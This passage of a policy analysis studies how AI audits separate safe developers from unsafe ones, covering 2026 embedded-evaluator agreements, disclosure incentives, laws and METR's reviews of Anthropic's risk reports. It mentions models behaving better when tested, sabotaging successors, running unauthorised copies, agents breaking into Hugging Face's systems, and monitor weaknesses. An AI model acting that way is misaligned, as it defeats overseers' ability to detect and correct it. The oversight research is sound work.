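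Nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. This may be because the regulator threatened to close a factory or cut off its power in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Honest reports changed factories' behavior only where a serious penalty was likely. An honest AI audit may likewise have little effect on a developer if nobody acts on its findings.

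Duflo and colleagues can't say how much each part of the reform contributed, because every reformed factory got all the parts and there were too few factories to test them separately. They also doubt that some parts would work alone. If factories still chose their auditors, paying those auditors from a central fund wouldn't stop factories from choosing lenient ones. Without repeat measurements, auditors could take the higher fee and keep inventing numbers.

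Reported pollution at reformed factories rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus made auditors more truthful. But the bonus began everywhere at once, so another change at the start of the year could have caused the rise. A government that set up a central fund for AI audits without the other three parts of the reform couldn't count on an 80% fall in false reports.

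The experiment tests whether an auditor reports what it finds. It provides much less evidence about whether a company will let an auditor find anything, since a factory can't easily hide its chimney. But factories knew when auditors were coming and could run their pollution-control equipment for the day, much as a model might behave better when it recognises a test.

Rare hazards make repeat measurement harder. A factory pollutes every day, so a second team can tell within a few visits whether an auditor's readings are too low. Suppose five AI developers each release four models a year, one model in ten has a serious hazard, and a second team re-examines a random 20% of the models at a depth of 3. Even if the first auditors missed every hazard, the second team would expose a miss only about once every two and a half years. It also couldn't tell whether the first auditor had been lax or unlucky,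 because an honest auditor working at depth 0.6 misses 55% of unsafe models, so a bonus for accuracy would mostly reward luck.

Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative from Rahman (2012), in which the person who hires the monitor secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. For AI, that could mean occasionally giving auditors a model with a planted flaw, like those in *AuditBench*, without telling them which model it is. The developer would probably have to build the flawed copy, since auditors would notice an unfamiliar model, and somebody would have to make sure the developer didn't warn the auditors.

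The small number of AI developers could make auditors more or less reliable. Duflo and colleagues expect auditors to care more about their reputations in concentrated markets, but they point out that American financial auditors and rating agencies still needed regulators to keep them reliable. They also suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where it takes a long time to learn a client's books. An AI auditor assigned by lottery for three weeks might spend most of that time learning how the developer's systems work.

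The reform's estimated cost was about $1,300 per factory and its estimated benefit perhaps $7,300, though Duflo and colleagues call these numbers far from definitive. An AI audit costs hundreds of times as much, and nobody can put a dollar value on the harm it prevents in the same way.

### How people read silence

Between 26% and 36% of the factories in each group filed no audit report in a given year, although the regulator could close them for not filing. Some had shut down or changed their products, and others said the rules didn't apply to them. Duflo and colleagues found signs that, under the old rules, the factories that didn't file included especially dirty ones. A missing report could therefore mean heavy pollution or an innocent change of business, and a redaction is ambiguous in the same way.

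*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory game that removed the innocent explanations for silence. A sender with private information chose whether to disclose it, and a receiver then had to act. If unravelling had worked, only senders with the worst information would have stayed silent.

Senders instead disclosed good information and withheld bad. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to respond, and on average their expectations were correct. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. The senders' behaviour looks more like a sensible response to trusting receivers than a failure of reasoning.

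A small calculation, with invented numbers, shows how much room trusting readers create. Let quality lie evenly between 0 and 1, let every developer have a test result, and let a share g of readers assume that a silent developer is average, at 1/2. The remaining readers reason correctly. If developers below some quality t stay silent, correct readers rate them at t/2, and a developer exactly at t must do equally well either way:

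g × 1/2 + (1 − g) × t/2 = t,

which gives t = g/(1 + g). If a quarter of readers are trusting, the worst 20% of developers can hide. If half are, the worst third can.

Expert auditors should be harder to fool than the players in laboratory experiments, because they know that developers run tests and which results are missing. But even an expert may read dozens of redacted pages and never learn what was redacted, so a habit of giving developers the benefit of the doubt could last a whole career. A trusted third party could provide some feedback by later telling the auditor which redactions had hidden bad results.

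The auditor's report can also list every test result that the auditor asked for and did not receive, so that readers who know less than the auditor and would otherwise overlook the missing results notice them. In the calculation above, the group that can hide shrinks from the worst third to the worst 9% when the share of trusting readers falls from 50% to 10%.

The laboratory game leaves out competitors, who may change what others can infer from a company's silence. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models an AI company that has found evidence of a dangerous capability. A public warning lets others prepare defences, but it also hints at the company's progress, and a rival may respond by speeding up its own research. In the model, the most advanced companies lose the most from this, so they withhold warnings more often. Someone who took their silence as a sign of a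 worse product would be mistaken about the reason for it.

Paying companies to report does not remove the problem. In one of the model's equilibria, a larger subsidy produces more warnings but also makes each one more likely to provoke a reaction from a rival. Ding finds that adding a narrower, confidential channel alongside the public one can greatly reduce this reaction. These are theoretical predictions. Players in the race experiment did hurry after their opponents had, but they were responding to an unsafe move, not to a warning. Jin and colleagues' game could test the theory if it added a third player who profits from what the sender reveals.

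### Short and long software trials

Gan and Wu's seller offers a trial because the buyer learns from using the product. *Design and Evaluation of Optimal Free Trials* (Yoganarasimhan, Barzegary and Pani, 2021) analyses the largest test of how long such a trial should last. A company that sells a suite of complex software, and used to give everyone 30 days free, randomly gave 337,724 new users 7, 14 or 30 days of full access.

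| | 7 days | 14 days | 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who subscribed | 15.4% | 15.0% | 14.7% |
| Average days on which they used the software | 1.7 | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| Average days between last use and the end of the trial | 4.6 | 9.8 | 21.1 |

The shortest trial produced the most subscriptions, about 5% more than the 30-day trial. That difference is small but unlikely to be due to chance. The 14-day trial did not differ reliably from the 30-day one.

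People who had longer to learn were less likely to buy, which seems to conflict with the idea that trials work through learning. Yoganarasimhan and colleagues still find some support for that idea. Longer trials caused people to use the software more, and heavier users were more likely to subscribe. But longer trials also left more idle time at the end, and people who stopped using the software long before the trial ended subscribed less. They may have forgotten about it or decided they didn't need it.

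The effect of trial length is better established than the reason for it, because only the first part of that explanation rests on random assignment. The company randomly chose who got 30 days, but users decided how much to use the software, and somebody who needs it for work will probably both use it more and pay for it. Yoganarasimhan and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote. Their explanation has also changed. The earlier version of the paper, *Design and Evaluation of Personalized Free Trials* (2020), described the users who did best with 7 days as more likely to be "free-riders", people who finish a job during the trial and leave. The 2021 version rejects free-riding as the explanation because heavy users subscribed more often.

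The experiment can't show whether a generous trial signals a good product, because trial lengths were assigned at random and so didn't reflect what the company knew. Users also learned the length only after starting, which kept those with short trials from dropping out unobserved but meant that the length couldn't attract anyone. The experiment doesn't show that a trial beats no trial either, since everybody got one. Yoganarasimhan and colleagues cite a small field experiment by Scott (1976) in which a free two-week newspaper trial did not lead to more subscriptions, though it may have had too few participants to detect a modest effect.

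A seller can also limit features instead of time. Sunada (2018), in *Customer Learning and Revenue-Maximizing Trial Design*, compares the two designs using a model and observational data. The comparison depends partly on whether learning about one feature also teaches users about the others. Auditors face a similar question when a developer offers more days instead of deeper access. In Lamerton and Roger's experiment, extra days of prompting would have been a poor substitute for the training data.

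Another difference is that the company wanted to sell subscriptions, while an audit is meant to produce an accurate judgement. A user who subscribed after a week might have been wrong to do so. An auditor who reached a favourable verdict sooner because the audit was short would help only the developer.

Auditors are probably more like the software's experienced users than its beginners. Beginners used the product only a little more when they had a longer trial, and did better with a week. Experienced users made more use of the extra time and were less put off by periods of inactivity. A policy that matched trial length to each user's background gave 7 days to 69% of users, 14 days to 23% and 30 days to 8%. Yoganarasimhan and colleagues estimate that this policy would raise subscriptions by 6.8% compared with giving everyone 30 days, while giving everyone 7 days would raise them by 5.6%.

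A professional auditor won't forget to test a model, but it can lose days to a broken account or an unanswered question. In the illustrative model, if a team with 30 days of full access can work on only 15 of them, an unsafe model's chance of passing rises from 5% to 22%. An access agreement could prevent this by counting only the days when access works.

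## What access agreements, pledges and laws grant and withhold

Developers and auditors negotiate other terms besides the number of working days, and agreements from 2026 show how much these vary. In February and March, METR ran a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team "employee-like access", according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four groups, including Apollo Research and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab.

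| | METR's pilot | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo | OpenAI and Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | METR ran the exercise; each company agreed to join | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves each staff member |
| What the auditor sees | Top internal models, raw reasoning, non-public facts about internal use | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers | A handful of models, raw reasoning, selected tests, past transcripts |
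| For how long | One month | Ongoing, under Anthropic's pledge | Four months | Six weeks |
| Who pays | METR's donors; companies supply model use | METR's donors; Anthropic supplies equipment and workspace | Unclear | Transluce takes no fee; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| Who may redact | Each company, for its own non-public information | Anthropic, within preset categories | OpenAI may request it for confidential information | OpenAI may request it for non-public information |
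| Is refusal visible? | No: silent exit, and few redactions flagged | Partly: METR has disclosed redactions | Yes: Apollo can explain its limits | Yes: Transluce will list requests that OpenAI declined |
| What follows a bad finding | METR may publish it, perhaps without a name | METR may publish it; Anthropic has no veto | Apollo may publish it, perhaps without the evidence | A public report, and a full one for a board committee |

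Access agreements, pledges and laws can all be judged by whether an unsafe developer loses more than a safe one by accepting, refusing or narrowing the terms. If an unsafe developer would lose more by accepting, a developer's agreement to take part is some evidence of safety. If developers lose nothing by refusing or narrowing the terms, one with something to hide can avoid the audit.

### METR's pilot with four developers

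The pilot examined whole companies instead of a single model before its release. METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but METR showed them a draft a week before publication, as a courtesy, and made minor edits after reading their comments.

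METR calls this a meaningful improvement on earlier agreements, which required METR to submit some reports for approval. But OpenAI kept a right to block some conclusions when METR later evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June.

Any company could leave the pilot silently before it approved the release of its information. The order of the steps suggests that a company could read its private report before deciding whether to stay. The public report names four participants, but readers cannot tell whether a fifth started and left. As in the illustrative model of an audit, a silent exit does less to deter an unsafe developer from joining.

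A company that stayed could redact or anonymise any non-public information about itself. Suppose METR had found a serious gap at one of the four companies and described it without saying which. Readers would then put the chance that any particular company was responsible at 25%. The company with the gap would benefit, since naming it would have raised that chance to 100%, while the other three would come under suspicion for something they hadn't done. All four would lose equally from a bad finding, so that loss would not keep an unsafe company out.

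METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Companies removed several interesting supporting details that did not meet that standard. Apart from the exceptions noted in the report, METR found that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, but readers have to rely on its judgement about that.

METR was also unusually frank about how its need for good working relationships affected that judgement. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason, and it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and dropping a claim it couldn't defend is ordinary good practice. But all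 these choices made the report gentler on the companies, and readers can't tell by how much.

An unsafe company therefore lost little more than a safe one by joining, and either could leave without public consequences. The pilot is valuable for what METR saw, and the participation of four companies adds little. The generous terms may have been necessary to get four rivals to share their best internal models in a process with no established template. METR wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies disclose to the assessor and to the public, and it tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

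### The argument for moving inside

Until recently, outside groups often tested only the final checkpoint, the saved version of a model that the developer is about to release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is not enough. First, some of the worst risks may arise inside the company long before release, for example if a misaligned model runs copies of itself without permission or sabotages the training of its successor. Second, many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use of the model and how staff respond to an alarm. Third, models may be able to recognize when they are being tested, which is called evaluation awareness.

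Apollo's main example is the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. The trouble arose much earlier in development, so Apollo argues that tests of a final checkpoint couldn't have caught it. In the illustrative model, an audit has a depth of zero, however long it lasts, if the hazard is an unmonitored internal system and the auditor sees only the finished model.

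Apollo was taking steps to become an embedded evaluator when it wrote this, so it had an interest in the conclusion. The first two reasons are still convincing, because they concern things that a test of the final checkpoint can't examine. The third is a weaker argument for embedding, because an embedded evaluator still has to build tests that a model won't recognise, although internal records would help.

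In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to doing so whether or not the others did. The evaluators would check that the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents and help assess the training process as well as finished models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge on 12 September.

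The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of evaluation groups, replied with an open letter on 18 September. Its signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. As The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reports, the letter asked for the following conditions:

- the same access to systems, data, tools and workspaces as the company's internal assessors
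- freedom to publish results
- protection from retaliation
- unhampered access to the board and other governing bodies
- evaluators with different specialities and perspectives at each company.

The coalition includes METR, which later took up posts at both companies, so some of the people who wrote the conditions stood to work under those terms. They still had good reason to ask for them. Employee-level access increases the chance that an evaluator finds a hazard, and freedom to publish increases what the developer loses if that happens. Both conditions mainly burden a developer that has a hazard to find. A route to the board matters when the evaluator can't publish the evidence, because somebody with power over the managers can still see it.

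### Anthropic's terms for METR

Anthropic announced on 15 October that the METR team had started. The stated aim is to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of the company's systems and the company's own. Anthropic says it does not publish everything because some of the information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive.

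EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices, on its equipment, with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. METR may publish what it finds, and Anthropic says it cannot veto publication. Anthropic can require redactions within categories of sensitive information that it defined in advance, and it decides whether a passage belongs in one of them.

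Preset redaction categories are better than none, because a developer can't invent a new one after seeing a bad result. But a category such as "training information" could cover both a secret method and a record of how that method made the model deceptive. Since Anthropic decides what falls within the category, an unsafe developer under the same terms could redact that record as easily as a safe developer could redact the method.

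When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than the one announced in October. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the material could accelerate other AI developers.

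METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. It could also disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed. A reader of such a report knows that evidence is missing and roughly what kind, which the pilot's readers couldn't count on, but still can't check METR's reasoning.

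Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, lacks real independence, and holds no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would disqualify many METR employees from auditing Anthropic.

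Auditors' independence is partly a matter of degree. METR relies on donations, has a conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose any conflict it can't remove. Anthropic's conditions for evaluators rule out holding equity in the company. Social ties are harder to regulate, and they are common in a small field where most experts know each other.

The objection about authority is more serious. Anthropic compares the arrangement to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they supervise. But Anthropic could end METR's access, which a bank can't do to its examiners. Because Anthropic has announced the programme and the start of METR's work, it could not end the access quietly. Doing so would do some damage to its reputation, unlike a silent exit from the pilot, though a company that expected a disastrous finding might accept that damage.

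Anthropic's terms come closer than the pilot's did to a screen that separates safe developers from unsafe ones. Six people with the access of internal risk assessors are more likely to find a hazard than a team that works from an API, so an unsafe developer has more to fear from letting them in. The weak point is that a developer can keep the arrangement but narrow it by redacting more of what the reviewers find. The public will find it hard to tell whether the redactions protect secrets from rivals or hide embarrassing results.

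Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face, which gives it some of the variety that the open letter asked for. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, pointed out at a conference on the day of Anthropic's announcement that evaluators use inconsistent methods, which makes their results hard to compare, and that repeating a test may require access to the model's weights. An outside team could repeat METR's work, the way a second team repeated the pollution readings in Gujarat, only if Anthropic gave it access.

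### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI already had some outside experts probing its models and others reviewing its methods for assessing risk. Its new agreements, announced on 16 November, bring four outside groups closer to the work, each with its own subject. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and deciding when to publish.

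Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether models try to subvert the company's control over them or their successors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions: whether training rewards subversion, whether demanding tests can bring it out, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, a right it calls "meta-transparency".

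*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms for its two planned reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and the reader's ability to assess them.

Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how that affects its conclusions.

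This rule works better for good news than for bad. Suppose a researcher tells Apollo that OpenAI never penalised a model's chain of thought. OpenAI can easily attest to that if it is true but would have to lie formally if it is false, so an unsafe developer would find the statement harder to make. Now suppose an employee says that nobody reads the alarms from a certain monitor. OpenAI may decline to attest to this out of embarrassment if it is true, and must decline if it is false, so readers would see the same refusal either way. They would learn more if OpenAI had to state on the record whether it disputed the claim.

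METR plans two assessments at OpenAI. In the first, it will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI agreed to provide checkpoints from the run, transcripts and its monitors' records. Within that scope, METR would set its own priorities. Choosing the largest run gives outsiders a simple criterion and leaves OpenAI less freedom to offer a small run that it knows went well. But the first assessment doesn't cover smaller runs, so it won't help find misbehaviour that occurs only in those. The second assessment would test OpenAI's monitoring, but the two had only a preliminary agreement on it.

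Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest set of terms. Transluce staff will spend six weeks from early December reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, to see how well those tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Transluce can ask for more access during the review, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then publish what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions.

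Publishing a developer's refusals shows readers where it narrowed an audit, which they can't see if the auditor quits silently or the report has unmarked redactions. If OpenAI declined three requests for records of the same training stage, readers could ask about that stage. A safe developer could have a good reason to decline, but it would also have a reason to explain why or to offer a substitute, such as letting one person read the records on site.

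Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. OpenAI would therefore face no public consequences if Transluce found a hazard in one, although Apollo expects some of the worst risks to arise in internal models. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to it. The deterrent effect of a finding about an internal model therefore depends on what the committee does with it. Transluce's terms do not require OpenAI to fix a problem or delay a release.

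Goodfire will study the internal workings of OpenAI's models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use the findings to make the models safer. It will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the offer down. The work may well improve OpenAI's models, but it does little to separate safe developers from unsafe ones, since both would welcome private advice on fixing a fault.

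### The dispute over Altman's pledge

Many AI safety researchers consider these agreements a retreat. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) contrasts the November terms with Altman's promise of "employee-like access" two months earlier. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow access and that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees. None of the groups can read the messages staff send one another on the company's internal Slack.

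Apollo may speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Von Arx values interviews because employees can point out what outsiders are missing.

An example with invented numbers shows why the approved list matters. Suppose 20 of a developer's 1,000 employees know about a serious problem, and an auditor interviews 30 people. Picking them at random gives the auditor about a 46% chance of interviewing at least one of the 20. If the developer leaves those 20 off the list, the chance is zero unless one of them comes forward knowing that the employer will hear about it. An approved list has almost no downside for a safe developer, but it could keep an unsafe developer from being exposed.

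OpenAI says that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects its relationships with assessors to deepen. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people outside the approved list and have a way to get official statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said the access is deep and covers some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

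The critics are right that the programme falls short of what Altman promised. Transluce itself warns that its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee. Mowshowitz also concludes that the programme falls short, though he welcomes the choice of groups and the subjects they will study. He notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's promise and presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under a White House accord, which he finds plausible.

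It is hard to tell from the shortfall whether OpenAI's models are safe. A safe developer might also have started small, because two months is a short time in which to give outsiders secure access to a company's code and conversations. But a developer that had found something alarming after making the pledge would have reason to offer the same limited terms. OpenAI and Transluce plan a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access. OpenAI's explanation will be more credible if that access arrives, and less credible if the terms stay the same after the assessors have shown that they can keep secrets.

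### The White House accord

The accord behind OpenAI's claim dates from September 2026. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, but it set no deadlines. They agreed on dates in early December with the government's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company committed to |
|---|---|
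| End of December 2026 | Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models; engage an outside auditor; publish a schedule for introducing technical safeguards |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those safeguards; try to have independent board members meet to check that the company is complying |

The pledges remain voluntary, and as Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, release several models and still be waiting for its first report.

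The accord gives six named companies the same deadline, so people will notice if one of them has no auditor in January. But safe and unsafe developers can both hire one. Suppose an unsafe developer picks an auditor who accepts five working days with 40% of full access. At the rate of discovery used earlier, the audit has a depth of 0.2, and the unsafe model passes 82% of the time. Both kinds of developer would meet the deadline, so the public would learn almost nothing from seeing a company meet it.

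Gujarat's factories were also legally required to commission outside audits, but this didn't make the reports honest while the factories chose and paid the auditors. People would learn more from the accord if it set a minimum level of access and required the companies to publish the scope of each audit. Anthropic planned to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. Funding from outside the company would at least remove one reason for an auditor to be lenient.

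The US government has also asked to test models before the UK's AI Security Institute does. If the release date is fixed, this leaves the UK institute less time. Suppose it would have had 20 working days with 40% of full access, and the American tests take up the first 10. The depth of the British tests falls from 0.8 to 0.4, and an unsafe model's chance of passing them rises from 45% to 67%. If the two governments shared their results, much of that loss would disappear. Either way, the order of testing affects developers of safe and unsafe models alike, so it reveals nothing about a particular developer's model.

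### What the law adds

Laws can impose consequences that a voluntary agreement can't, because a developer can't opt out of a law. The European Union, California and New York have each adopted rules for developers of the most advanced models. The table gives the main terms of these rules as adopted.

| | Outside evaluation | Penalties for false information | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Companies that sign the code agree to outside evaluation of models with systemic risk, with exceptions | Up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Fines from August 2026 |
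| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | No duty to hire an auditor; large developers must report how far outside evaluators took part | Up to $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | No duty to hire an auditor | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | January 2027 |

The EU's code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, is the only one of the three that calls for outside evaluation before release. Signing it is voluntary, and Meta declined. A signatory can skip the outside evaluation if its model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already gone through the process, or if the company searched early and found no qualified evaluators. In the second case, the company must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

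Both exceptions depend on things the developer knows best. A company with a worrying model has more reason than others to describe it as similar to an older, safer one. Outsiders can more easily check whether there was a shortage of evaluators, especially if the company advertised publicly. One example of a proper search in the code is a call open for 20 business days.

The AI Act itself goes further than the code by letting the European Commission evaluate a model, appoint independent experts to do so and demand access, including to source code. A developer that refuses can face a fine on the same scale as one that supplies misleading information. Of the rules discussed here, only this one lets someone other than the developer set the depth of an audit. A safe developer would pay a fine to protect its secrets only if they were very valuable, while an unsafe one might also pay to avoid exposure.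 The power will deter developers from refusing only if they expect the Commission to use it.

California's act targets what developers tell the public. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves this purpose and is also designed to address the EU's code. The act prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts those that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

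That prohibition passes the test in principle, since a developer with a safe model can describe it truthfully and an unsafe one has to lie or keep quiet. But its penalties are small. A company with $50 billion in yearly revenue earns $1 million in under 11 minutes. If a misleading statement would gain it $10 million, a $1 million fine wouldn't deter it even if discovery were certain. A European fine of 3% of turnover, or $1.5 billion, would deter it if the chance of paying were above about 0.7%. Reputational damage might matter more than either fine, and a developer could face several California penalties for several statements.

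California also regulates redactions in the documents that developers must publish. Developers may remove trade secrets and material that would endanger security, but they must describe the kind of information removed and explain why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. An official who later suspects that a company used "trade secret" to cover a failed test would have a full text to compare with the published one. The rule applies to the developer's own documents and gives an outside auditor no right to overrule a redaction in a report like METR's.

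The act protects certain employees who report serious dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the relevant responsibility. Those recipients do not include an embedded evaluator from an outside group. An OpenAI employee who knew of an ignored alarm would therefore have clearer legal protection for telling the attorney general than for telling Apollo.

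New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after negotiations that brought it close to California's law. The act requires developers to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours and creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. The act's higher penalty, for repeat violations, would cost the company in the example about half an hour's revenue.

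## Cases that compare public statements with what evaluators saw

An auditor who reads both a developer's public claims and the private material behind them can check whether the public version is accurate. METR did this several times for Anthropic between October 2025 and November 2026. It mostly agreed with Anthropic's conclusions about risk, but it repeatedly found that the evidence was weaker than the public claims suggested, or that the public wording was more reassuring than the private material justified.

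### The 2025 sabotage report

In 2025 Anthropic argued that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. The company examined nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors. It based this conclusion on three claims: Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks, it could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and it was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

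METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) took about two months. METR read the unredacted report, a parallel review by another Anthropic team, and samples of data from the company's alignment tests. It also had Anthropic complete an assurance checklist like the one OpenAI had answered for GPT-5.

Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible. It revised parts of its report and later published information about the problem alongside another model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The first answer looks like an honest mistake, but an auditor who accepted it would have trusted the chain of thought too much. METR's main remaining disagreement also concerned what the chain of thought could reveal. METR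 thought Opus 4 could have learned to pursue misaligned goals without putting them into words, though it considered this unlikely and agreed that the risk of sabotage was low.

The review also improved what the public could read. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed 3 and 9. METR judged Anthropic's redactions to be small, clearly marked and justified. Only the redactions about how much computing went into Opus 4, and how Opus 4.1 differed from it, affected METR's assessment. On METR's recommendation, Anthropic told readers what kind of information it had shared with METR on those points. METR could not verify the computing estimates.

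METR said at the time that its practices would not have withstood a developer trying to game the review. Its attempt to verify Anthropic's checklist answers shows why. METR asked to interview employees who had not seen the answers, and Anthropic put out a call for volunteers and let METR contact them and other staff privately. By publication, METR had managed one interview, which revealed no substantial inconsistencies. If one in five knowledgeable employees knew that an answer was false and would say so, one interview would have a 20% chance of exposing the falsehood, and ten would have an 89% chance.

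### The February 2026 risk report

In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, and thought it generally represented the evidence clearly. METR was more critical in May, when it reviewed a section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic argued there that Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field.

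Part of the argument rested on a survey of Anthropic employees who used the model. With access to additional non-public material, METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as negative. METR also thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the response options were coarse, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

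METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.6, but it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. It was persuaded by evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated a key field. Anthropic planned changes to the report in response, and METR published a second review that covered them. Checking only whether a conclusion is correct can miss a poor argument, which matters because the company may reuse that argument for a more capable model.

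The February report also shows that a developer can avoid scrutiny of its redactions by leaving evidence out of the report from the start. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. But the report contained no specific redactions for METR to comment on, and METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave the evidence out.

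METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating any of it. Six months later, METR and Anthropic disagreed over how to describe such a speed-up.

### Misalignment in the August 2026 report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered both misalignment and automated research. METR reviewed the two sections separately and with very different access.

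Anthropic argued in the misalignment section of its Risk Report that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed that claim for METR using only the internal version of the report, without the employee-like access that Anthropic announced that month. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited abilities, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

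The public version left out some examples that appeared in the internal one. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold the examples, since a detailed account of how a monitor failed could help someone evade it. But leaving them out gave the public too favourable a picture of the monitoring, which readers could not have corrected without METR.

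Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, and did neither. METR made minor changes after reading the company's comments and kept all its conclusions. Anthropic's restraint is some evidence of good faith, though readers would not see a review that a developer had vetoed.

### Acceleration in the August 2026 report

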